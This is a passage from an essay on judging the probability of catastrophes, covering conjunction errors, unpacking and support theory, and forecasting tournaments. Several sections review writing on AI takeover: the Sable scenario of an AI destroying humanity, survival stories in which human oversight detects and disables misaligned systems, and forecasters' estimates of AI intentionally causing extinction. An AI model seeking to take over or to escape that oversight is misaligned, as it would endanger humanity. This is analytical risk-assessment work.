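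But all three might need diesel that nobody can pump without electricity. If governments failed to move food for that reason, the other two would probably fail as well. If each of those then has a 0.9 chance of failing, the chance of famine after a long outage becomes 32%. Ways of averting a catastrophe can also share steps, and a listener who overlooks them will underestimate the risk.

### One story among many

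Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known recent version of the many-routes argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Part I argues in general terms that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, and a later part tells a story in which an AI called Sable does so. In an online supplement, *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write. They don't expect its details to come true, since each one could be wrong. They compare forecasting the order of technical breakthroughs to forecasting the exact weather a month ahead.

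The supplement sketches three other ways the story could begin. Researchers might find a better way for AI systems to learn or remember. Progress might stall for years, until somebody finds a new algorithm. Or AI might improve slowly, with people patching each problem as it appears, until one ordinary day the systems are collectively able to push humanity aside. Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly all such paths end the same way, which would make the ending an "easy call" even though the path is unpredictable. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories might persuade people better than one, but add that their case ultimately rests on the arguments in Part I.

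Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a flaw in the Sable story doesn't refute their view. But the three alternative openings are all ways for AI to become powerful, and many sceptics doubt what comes after that. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that AI somehow becomes powerful enough, and a 2% chance that it would then destroy humanity. Together these give a 1.8% chance of catastrophe, and no number of extra openings could raise it above 2%. To persuade this person, they have to raise the 2%, which depends on their claims about how AI systems come to have goals and whether people could stop those systems. Adding more stories doesn't help much with that, particularly as writers can choose how the stories end.

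In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align with goals people would want it to have. This is a fair challenge, and three philosophers have taken it up more systematically.

### Starting from survival

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with an argument from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destruction here means extinction, near-extinction or a loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and the paper describes four ways that could happen.

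In a technical plateau, superintelligent AI proves too hard for anyone to build. The main objection is that progress so far, and the money and talent going into AI, suggest otherwise. Another is that millions of AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous without superintelligence. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. That would require countries to agree on the danger and keep to the ban for thousands of years, although each could gain by breaking it.

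In the other two stories, people build extremely powerful systems. In the alignment story, the systems' goals stop them from destroying humanity, but competition for resources and people's efforts to control the systems could cause conflict. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals. Oversight has to be more reliable as the systems become more powerful, and there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

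Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next. Destruction requires four tails in a row. This is the general formula for overlapping routes, applied to ways of surviving:

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau or alignment)

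They work through several imaginary people's estimates. Each figure is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
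| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their figures for each story differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonably confident and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would have to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of saving humanity in the remaining cases to keep their estimate of destruction at or below 5%.

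The approach makes an optimist say which story they are relying on. But the 5% depends heavily on the number of stories. If a fifth story had a 20% chance of succeeding after the other four failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 5%. A 50% chance would lower it to about 3%.

Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, proposes a fifth. There might be many superhuman AI systems with conflicting aims, and if one tried to take over, the others would stop it. In that world people haven't halted AI progress, many of the systems are misaligned, and humans aren't the ones keeping them in check. Dung compares this to the way no individual has destroyed humanity so far, since nobody can do it alone and large groups struggle to coordinate.

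Dung doesn't think it helps to add a catch-all for every other way of surviving, since nobody could estimate its probability. He concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe, because the list probably leaves some out. Arguments that describe particular routes to catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, give a lower bound for the same reason. Dung recommends building both lists and filling them with more concrete scenarios, which should bring the bounds closer together. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

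In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. A reason missing from the list is possible, they think, but would be fairly surprising. The comparison seems too favourable to their list, because we know why people miss parties from having seen it many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilization live through the arrival of superhuman AI.

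Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, questions whether one successful layer is enough, because some dangers build up slowly. In a financial crisis, for example, banks may run down their reserves for years before a shock exposes them. AI systems too weak to seize power might still gradually weaken the institutions that depend on them, in which case a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AI systems can cause extinction over hundreds of years, they are too powerful for the world to have reached a technical plateau as the reply defines it. This preserves the formula but makes a plateau harder to reach, so anyone who considered only a sudden takeover when estimating the probability of a plateau should lower that estimate.

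Researchers also disagree about how probable a single layer is. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't substantiated their claim that powerful AI systems would enter destructive conflict with people. States, for example, also have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because they are roughly comparable in strength, and that their own argument requires only that alignment be uncertain.

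The risk of a shared cause applies here as it did with the diesel. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same picture of layers, which safety researchers call the Swiss cheese model, to discuss AI safety measures. Each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident normally gets through only when the holes line up. Four layers that each fail independently half the time will all fail together 6.25% of the time, but that rises to 50% if a single weakness causes all four failures. The formula can account for this, but only if people raise the later layers' failure probabilities after supposing that the earlier layers have failed.

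### How a long list can inflate the total

Splitting a catastrophe into too many required steps can make it look too improbable, and listing too many routes to it can make it look too likely. Suppose someone lists 50 independent routes to a famine and gives each one chance in a thousand, because anything lower feels overconfident. Their total comes to about 5%. If the routes really average one in a million, the total should be about 0.005%, so the estimate is a thousand times too high even though each number looked modest.

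Errors don't multiply in a sum as they did in the friend's five-step route. If the estimate for every route is double what it should be, the total is also double what it should be, however long the list. The total can become far too high when people won't write down a number below some minimum, because each extra route then adds at least that much. One badly overestimated route can also account for almost the whole total, while the other routes make it look better supported than it is.

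People often argue that there are lots of ways for things to go wrong, but never estimate and combine the probabilities. Their audience then assumes that the total is high. Experiments on unpacking suggest that listing specific possibilities can by itself raise people's estimates.

This objection applies only to lists whose routes people have overrated. It does apply to the famine estimate, which rose from 12 to 35 in a million because the listener gave two new causes of a long outage the same 0.02 as the first. If the listener chose 0.02 because it felt small enough, and the right figure for each new cause is 0.002, the outage step is 0.024 and the total is about 14 in a million. A grid engineer could probably say which figure is closer. Until then, the listener can estimate the chance of a months-long outage as a whole and check whether the three parts add up to something similar.

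Dung's lower bound has the same weakness. A total that omits some routes to catastrophe is too low only if the estimates for the included routes are not too high.

### Building sets of scenarios systematically

People usually collect disaster scenarios haphazardly and rarely put numbers on them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that work on catastrophic AI risk typically discusses uncertainty or explores several scenarios without explicitly modeling the probabilities. This makes the results hard to use for deciding which dangers to tackle first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks commonly discussed dangers into more detailed causal pathways so that people can plan a defence at each stage.

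Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a regular procedure in which some people invent catastrophes and others estimate what they would cost. They take the idea from terrorism insurance in the United States, where a government programme sent insurers a precise account of an imaginary attack and asked what it would cost them. In the scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, a kind of attack that has never happened.

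Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. In each round of their procedure, an agency writes a detailed scenario and sends it to a group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do, and they also keep track of real events. The agency then combines these estimates with the earlier ones and publishes the result. Each round moves one more catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

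They also calculate what somebody loses by relying only on the past. If a catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and does ξ worth of damage each time, the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. Someone who doesn't search for scenarios but has a chance π of noticing this one anyway will, on average, underestimate the loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years and does $100 billion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million a year. A person with an even chance of noticing it will miss $50 million of that on average.

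For the listener, the most useful part of the proposal is that it separates inventing a scenario from estimating its probability. The friend who invented the story has an interest in it, and an underwriter who had no part in it can more easily decide that its probability is close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to limit the influence of frightening scenarios as well as bring neglected ones to light. They warn that a procedure like this could lead to overreaction to an inflated estimate, especially in the early rounds, and that imagining the end of the world does not justify adopting the strictest possible rules.

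Carpenter and colleagues have designed and modelled this procedure but not tested it. The insurers in the terrorism exercise mainly had to estimate the damage, which is much easier than estimating how often such a bomb will go off. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating damage average out to zero, and that each round is independent of the next. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one real disaster can trigger another and that scenario writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. They maintain that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. That seems true only if the underwriters don't consistently overrate the scenarios they receive, because otherwise each new scenario adds to the error.

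A second project has users divide up the possibilities before they assign probabilities. In *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), Sean Herrington and other participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, present an interactive tree of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Users estimate the probability of each branch at every fork, and the probability of catastrophe at the end of each path. The tree combines these estimates as Ord and colleagues combined the cases of a sound and an unsound argument.

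The first fork separates worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. The next splits on whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. If it comes from one, the tree splits on whether that system has a working idea of the catastrophe it might cause, and then on whether it expects its actions to cause it. A simple missile-detection program with control over a nuclear arsenal would be dangerous without any such idea.

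The second post about the map explains that the branches at each fork must exclude one another and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The total is therefore a weighted average of the figures at the ends of the branches, so a user can't raise it just by splitting a branch into more parts. It can still be too high if the user overestimates the chance of catastrophe within the branches.

Someone who enters 50% at every step to express ignorance can get very different answers depending on which diagram they fill in. The tree's reset button sets every value to 50%, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe. Four survival stories at 50% each give 6.25%, and Silver's six stages at 50% each gave Trump less than 2%.

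While building the tree, Herrington's group found a route they had barely considered, in which a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI causes the disaster by mistake. They realized they had been assuming that an AI that causes a disaster must want it to happen. They compare this assumption to a chimpanzee's reasoning that creatures clever enough to fly to the moon could never be foolish enough to change their own planet's climate.

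The tree can also show where two people disagree. In one example, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the danger comes from several AI systems, and the other puts it at 15%. Persuading the first person to accept 15% would raise their overall estimate by 2.2 percentage points. If other forks account for much more of the gap between their overall estimates, they would do better to discuss those.

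Some readers objected that the branches divided the possibilities in the wrong places. One thought it hardly mattered whether an AI had a model of the catastrophe, and wanted to know whether governments would agree to a strong ban and how hard alignment would be. Herrington's group had looked for divisions that everyone could accept whatever their views, and admitted that some of these would be meaningless to some people and essential to others. Even when the branches cover every possibility, the user may learn little from them if nobody can estimate the probability within a branch any better than the total. For example, the listener could divide all famines into those that begin on a weekday and those that begin at a weekend, and would learn nothing more about the narrowest step.

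## Correct for the pull of a vivid story

The listener's estimate has risen from one in a million to 35 in a million, though nobody has measured anything. Psychologists have found that people raise their estimate of an outcome just because they have imagined it or heard it described in more detail. It is hard to say how much of the listener's increase comes from this effect, but experiments give some idea of how large it can be and what reduces it.

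### A cause can make its effect look more probable

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The average answer was 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which stop a few high answers from dominating many low ones.)

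The invasion and the break together can't be more probable than the break alone, by the conjunction rule, yet the forecasters rated them more than three times as probable. The true inconsistency was probably larger. If an invasion of Poland would have caused only half of all possible breaks, the two estimates are inconsistent by a factor of nearly seven.

Students at the University of British Columbia made the same mistake. One group estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, while another estimated a 3.1% chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood.

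The causal link seems to matter more than the extra detail. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the same error.

A cause also seems to raise estimates most when people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In one problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although this excludes killings for any other reason. The friend's story also supplies a cause that isn't obvious, since few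 people would connect a solar storm with empty shops until somebody mentioned the clocks.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both will happen, and the higher conditional figure pulls up their answer. In the listener's table, a famine has a 2% chance once an outage has lasted for months, while the friend's whole route has a chance of 6 in a million. Someone who vividly imagines the long outage may be thinking of a number more than 3,000 times too high for the friend's question. People don't simply swap one question for the other, however. Students estimated, on average, that 59% of the men over 55 had had heart attacks. Students who broke the conjunction rule had estimated that 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, which is lower but still far too high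 to be consistent with their other answers.

Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. In a set of medical problems, practising physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. The list for a patient with a blood clot in the lung included partial paralysis, a very atypical symptom, both alone and together with shortness of breath, a typical one. On average across the problems, 91% of the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms above the atypical symptom alone.

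Tversky and Kahneman thought people might give such answers partly because they are trying to say something useful. "Russia invades Poland and relations break down" is a more informative forecast than "relations break down", and we often accept less certainty in exchange for more information. But the wish to be informative can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same error when they place bets or estimate percentages.

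There are three reasons to be cautious about applying these results to the famine. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make them elsewhere. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question. The comparison shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not whether 0.47% was too high or 0.14% too low. The lowest answer on the scale was "less than 0.01%", and 0.01% is a hundred times the listener's first estimate of one in a million, so the experiment didn't test probabilities that small. If the story inflated the estimate for the friend's route by the same factor as in Istanbul, the 6 in a million should be a little under 2 in a million.

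### Imagining an outcome raises confidence in it

The effect also appears when people do the imagining themselves. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after they had to explain how it could be true or imagine it happening.

The psychologist Derek Koehler argued that this happens because people explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for what they know. While they do this, they see the problem in terms of that outcome, interpret the evidence in light of it, look for information that bears on it, and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a claim as true for a while is enough to raise their confidence in it, even if the story isn't especially vivid.

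This is awkward for the step-by-step method, which requires the listener to suppose that the satellites have failed, then that the networks have failed, and so on. After imagining a world without power for ten minutes, the listener may return to the second step and feel that 0.3 was too low. It seems sensible to write down each step's probability before supposing that the step has happened, and to change it later only for a reason one can state.

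Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate the probability of a stated outcome given a stated condition, even when nobody asks for an explanation. One of their examples is the chance that oil will rise above $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying it. Every figure in the listener's table after the first is a conditional prediction like this. If each of those four figures were 1.5 times what it should be, their product would be about five times what it should be. The probability of the friend's route would then be roughly 1.2 in a million instead of 6, which is close to the listener's original estimate.

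### Support theory and unpacking

People tend to give an event a higher probability when it is described in more detail. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler explained this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, people may give different probabilities to "death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although both describe the same event.

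According to the theory, each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If H is the claim a person is judging, A is the alternative and s is the support for each, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of specific ways it could happen. It can raise support by reminding people of forgotten possibilities or making familiar ones more prominent. Suppose the listener is judging whether a blackout will last for months, and "it lasts for months" has a support of 2 while "operators restore power sooner" has 98, so the judged probability is 2%. If naming three causes of a long blackout doubles its support to 4, the judged probability rises to 4/102, or 3.9%. If the listener instead unpacks the ways operators could restore power sooner and doubles that support to 196, the judged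 probability falls to 2/198, or 1%. Doubling both supports leaves it at 2%.

The formula treats the two sides alike, so a person's probabilities for H and A should add up to 100%. When a person judges each of three or more possibilities against all the others, the total should usually exceed 100%, because the possibility being judged is described specifically while its rivals are grouped under a general description.

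In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested both predictions. They gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each physician to judge the probability of one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
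| He lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| He lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the total should have been 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues then gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. This result counts against the idea that people simply overestimate whatever they have to judge, because this total should then have been well over 100% too. It also makes it less likely that the physicians took each question as a hint that the outcome was probable.

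The wording can change what people do as well as what they estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to another 148 medical students. One version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other also listed four more serious conditions. Both groups had the same facts about the patient, but 20% of those who read the first version recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the second.

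### When the rise corrects an omission

In some of these cases the higher estimate may be the better one. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On average, doctors with the short list gave a 50% probability to everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy, and those with the long list gave 69%. Doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis an average of 31%, and those with the long list gave it 16%.

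The experiment had no correct answer to compare these estimates with. But appendicitis is a well-known cause of pain in exactly that place, and doctors who gave gastroenteritis 31% had probably not allowed enough for it. The longer list seems to have corrected their oversight.

In the heart attack case, by contrast, physicians already knew that a patient might live for between one and ten years, so naming that period only drew attention to it. Redelmeier and colleagues noted that every group overestimated the frequencies reported in the medical literature. So unpacking may raise an estimate by reminding people of something relevant, which is a good reason to raise it, or by drawing their attention to something they already knew, which is not.

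By this standard, some of the listener's increase is legitimate. They had never considered a failure of the time signal, so their estimate of one in a million left it out. But they presumably already knew that storms and software faults can cause blackouts. If a detailed account of a software fault makes a long blackout feel more likely, the listener should ask what they learned about software from it.

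### Specialists and scenario exercises

Detailed scenarios can mislead experts especially easily. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years measuring the accuracy of experts' political forecasts. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, from "foxes", who are self-critical and draw on many ideas. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, and one might expect them to gain the most from considering more possibilities.

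Consultants sell businesses scenario exercises in which clients imagine a wide range of futures and build a full story for each. This is supposed to make the clients less overconfident. According to a 2006 post on the economics site Econlib, Tetlock tried it with political experts, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterward the average total for the Canadian outcomes was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and the foxes who specialized in the topic made the largest errors.

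LeCompte, in a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. When experts learned that their totals made no sense, hedgehogs tended to go back to their figures from before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during it. A listener who prides themselves on being open-minded should probably be more careful with the friend's story than someone who habitually dismisses such stories.

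This doesn't show that dismissing such scenarios is the better policy. Probabilities that total 158% must be wrong whatever happens to Canada, but Canada staying together is weak evidence of whether 5% or 15% was the better estimate of a break-up. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy. Hedgehogs also still did worse over the whole study.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar pattern in 2001 among experts on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The experts judged how likely a more violent ending had been as the crisis went on. Their probabilities added up to more when they considered the violent endings in separate, specific groups than when they judged them all together. The difference was largest among experts with less need for settled answers.

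Here too it is hard to know which figure was better. Everyone in the study knew the crisis had ended peacefully, and people who know how something ended tend to think that ending was always likely. Thinking through the alternatives may partly undo this. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts revisited the conditions at the time of their old forecasts, they remembered those forecasts more accurately. But when they imagined alternative histories, their totals again rose far above 100%.

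### When examples lower the estimate

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found this effect in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* when the named examples were untypical. In one question, students read about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and judged how likely she was to hate some types of pet. Other students judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three descriptions cover the same possibilities.

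The experiment used several questions like this one, with 162 students in Britain and the United States. The average estimate was 56.2% without an example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses. Students in an earlier experiment likewise thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than death from a natural cause.

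Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people who hear a general description already have typical cases in mind, so naming one of those changes little. An atypical example makes them include a case with very little support, and they may average the support for the cases when they should add it. Having the example in mind wasn't enough to produce this effect. Students who memorized a list containing the word "horses" before answering the general question gave an average of 55%.

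This is one fairly small experiment, and its result was less consistent across questions than across students. Still, it contradicts support theory's claim that unpacking can't reduce a description's support, and it suggests another way to misjudge the likelihood of the famine. If the friend's example of a technical failure had been a swarm of confused delivery robots, the listener might have lowered their estimate for every kind of technical failure. A far-fetched example is a poor reason to do that, because it doesn't make more ordinary failures less likely. People who want others to take a danger seriously can weaken their case by choosing their strangest scenario.

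### Corrections and the evidence for them

Tversky and Kahneman's most successful attempt to stop people breaking the conjunction rule used the health survey. Students estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack, and then how many were over 55 and had had one. Some gave percentages, and others gave a number of men out of 100. Some also estimated how many were over 55 before estimating how many fitted both descriptions.

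| Form of the answer | Share who broke the rule | Share who broke it after also estimating the men over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 25% | 11% |

Actual numbers of men make it easier to see that the older men with heart attacks are some of the men with heart attacks. *Support Theory* also reports that totals exceed 100% by less when people judge frequencies. The listener can use this by imagining that the satellites fail 10,000 times. On the figures for the friend's route, the networks fail in 3,000 of those cases, the outage lasts for months in 60, food transport stops in 12, and about one ends in a famine that kills a billion people. If the listener feels that food transport would stop in 100 cases, they can see that this is more than the 60 with long outages.

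Explaining the rule was much less effective. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with social justice as a student. In one group, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When another group read an argument for each answer, 65% preferred the argument for the wrong answer. When "bank teller" was changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error, as did 56% of people asked to choose a bet. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still got it wrong.

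Another suggestion is to estimate the general outcome before hearing the story, but this doesn't prevent the error by itself. The students in the health survey estimated the total number of heart attacks before they answered the second question, and in the percentage version most of them still gave the larger figure to the smaller group. The listener made the same error with the famine and the friend's route. An early estimate is useful because it shows how far the story has moved you. But it is only as good as the thinking behind it, and Tetlock's hedgehogs were lucky that their first answers were worth going back to.

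Unpacking the ways a scenario could fail has more direct support. *Support Theory* confirmed that spelling out the alternatives lowers the judged probability of the main claim, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend it as a way to reduce overconfidence. They advise doctors to compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail, because a specific diagnosis has an advantage over a vague set of others. The friend talked for most of a minute about how the power fails and never mentioned how it might be restored. The listener could spend as long imagining crews restarting the grid one region at a time, engineers setting the clocks by hand and governments sending the first fuel to food depots. But none of these experiments showed that the resulting estimates were more accurate, and someone determined to dismiss the famine could list reassuring possibilities as easily as the friend listed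 frightening ones.

Having different people judge the parts and the whole also helps, mainly in detecting the problem. The forecasters in Istanbul and the physicians in Tel Aviv judged their questions separately, and their answers were still inconsistent. Separate judges can't copy each other's figures to make the totals agree, so the inconsistency is easy to see, but somebody has to decide what to do about it.

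Suppose the listener asks a grid engineer, who hasn't heard the friend's story, how likely an outage is to last for months once the networks have failed. The engineer says 2.4%. Using that instead of the listener's 6% would lower the total from 35 to 14 in a million. The listener can then tell the engineer the three causes behind the 6%. If the engineer had forgotten that an uneven shutdown might wreck transformers, that is a good reason to go above 2.4%. If the engineer had already considered all three, listing the causes probably inflated the listener's estimate. This procedure follows from the experiments, but they didn't test it.

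The simplest correction is to make the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. In the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, some participants learned to do this in a course on developing scenarios. The project's training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgment. The course also taught skills such as examining assumptions and considering best and worst cases, so the improvement can't be credited to this correction alone.

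Estimates can also be distorted even when they add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues told all the Stanford doctors that their probabilities should add up to 100%, and the length of the list still changed the answers. Dividing each estimate by the total doesn't solve this either. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up, then raises these to 88% and 70% after a scenario exercise. Dividing both by 1.58 yields 56% and 44%. The chance of a break-up is still more than twice what it was, because the exercise inflated the dramatic outcome more than the dull one.

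Checking the total barely tests the famine estimate, because there are only two possibilities. A listener who has jumped to 10% for famine will readily assign 90% to no famine. The check is more useful for the long outage, which has several listed causes.

These corrections mostly make people's estimates consistent with each other, which is easier than making them accurate. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviewed methods for estimating the chance of rare, high-impact events, including expert judgment, statistical forecasting and prediction markets, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them. A listener could follow all the advice here and reach a consistent estimate of 14 in a million that is still wrong by a factor of ten, because nobody has checked how long the networks can run without their time signal.

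## Compare how sceptical forecasters responded to detailed arguments

With the grid engineer's figure, the listener's estimate for the famine is 14 in a million. There are no past cases to test it against, but the listener can compare their reaction with that of skilled forecasters who also started with very low estimates and then heard a much longer case for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, has run two studies that show how such forecasters responded. Participants in the first study disagreed most about AI, and the second dealt only with AI.

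### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

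Everyone began by forecasting alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. After that, the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts.

The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. These medians appear in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the institute's second study. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction by nuclear war or disease, but the gap was much wider for AI. After four months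 of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

Some readers doubted that the sceptics had heard a proper case. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and thought that a couple of months was too short to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant reported that discussion declined over the months. Another, who thought people were underrating AI, admitted being unprepared to explain why.

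### The 2023 study of sceptics and worriers

The institute designed its second study partly to answer these complaints. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

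The sceptics read a long series of essays on why AI might transform the world this century, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

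Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but mostly not because of the arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because, they said, politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a sceptic's, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and the group's mean fell from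 0.54% to 0.46%.

The lowest estimate among the sceptics rose from one in a billion to one in a million, which was the listener's starting estimate. This rise may mean little, because one sceptic raised their estimate only to correct a typing error.

### What they still disagreed about

The sceptics accepted much of the scenario. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median sceptic gave a 0.02% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 12%, 600 times as high.

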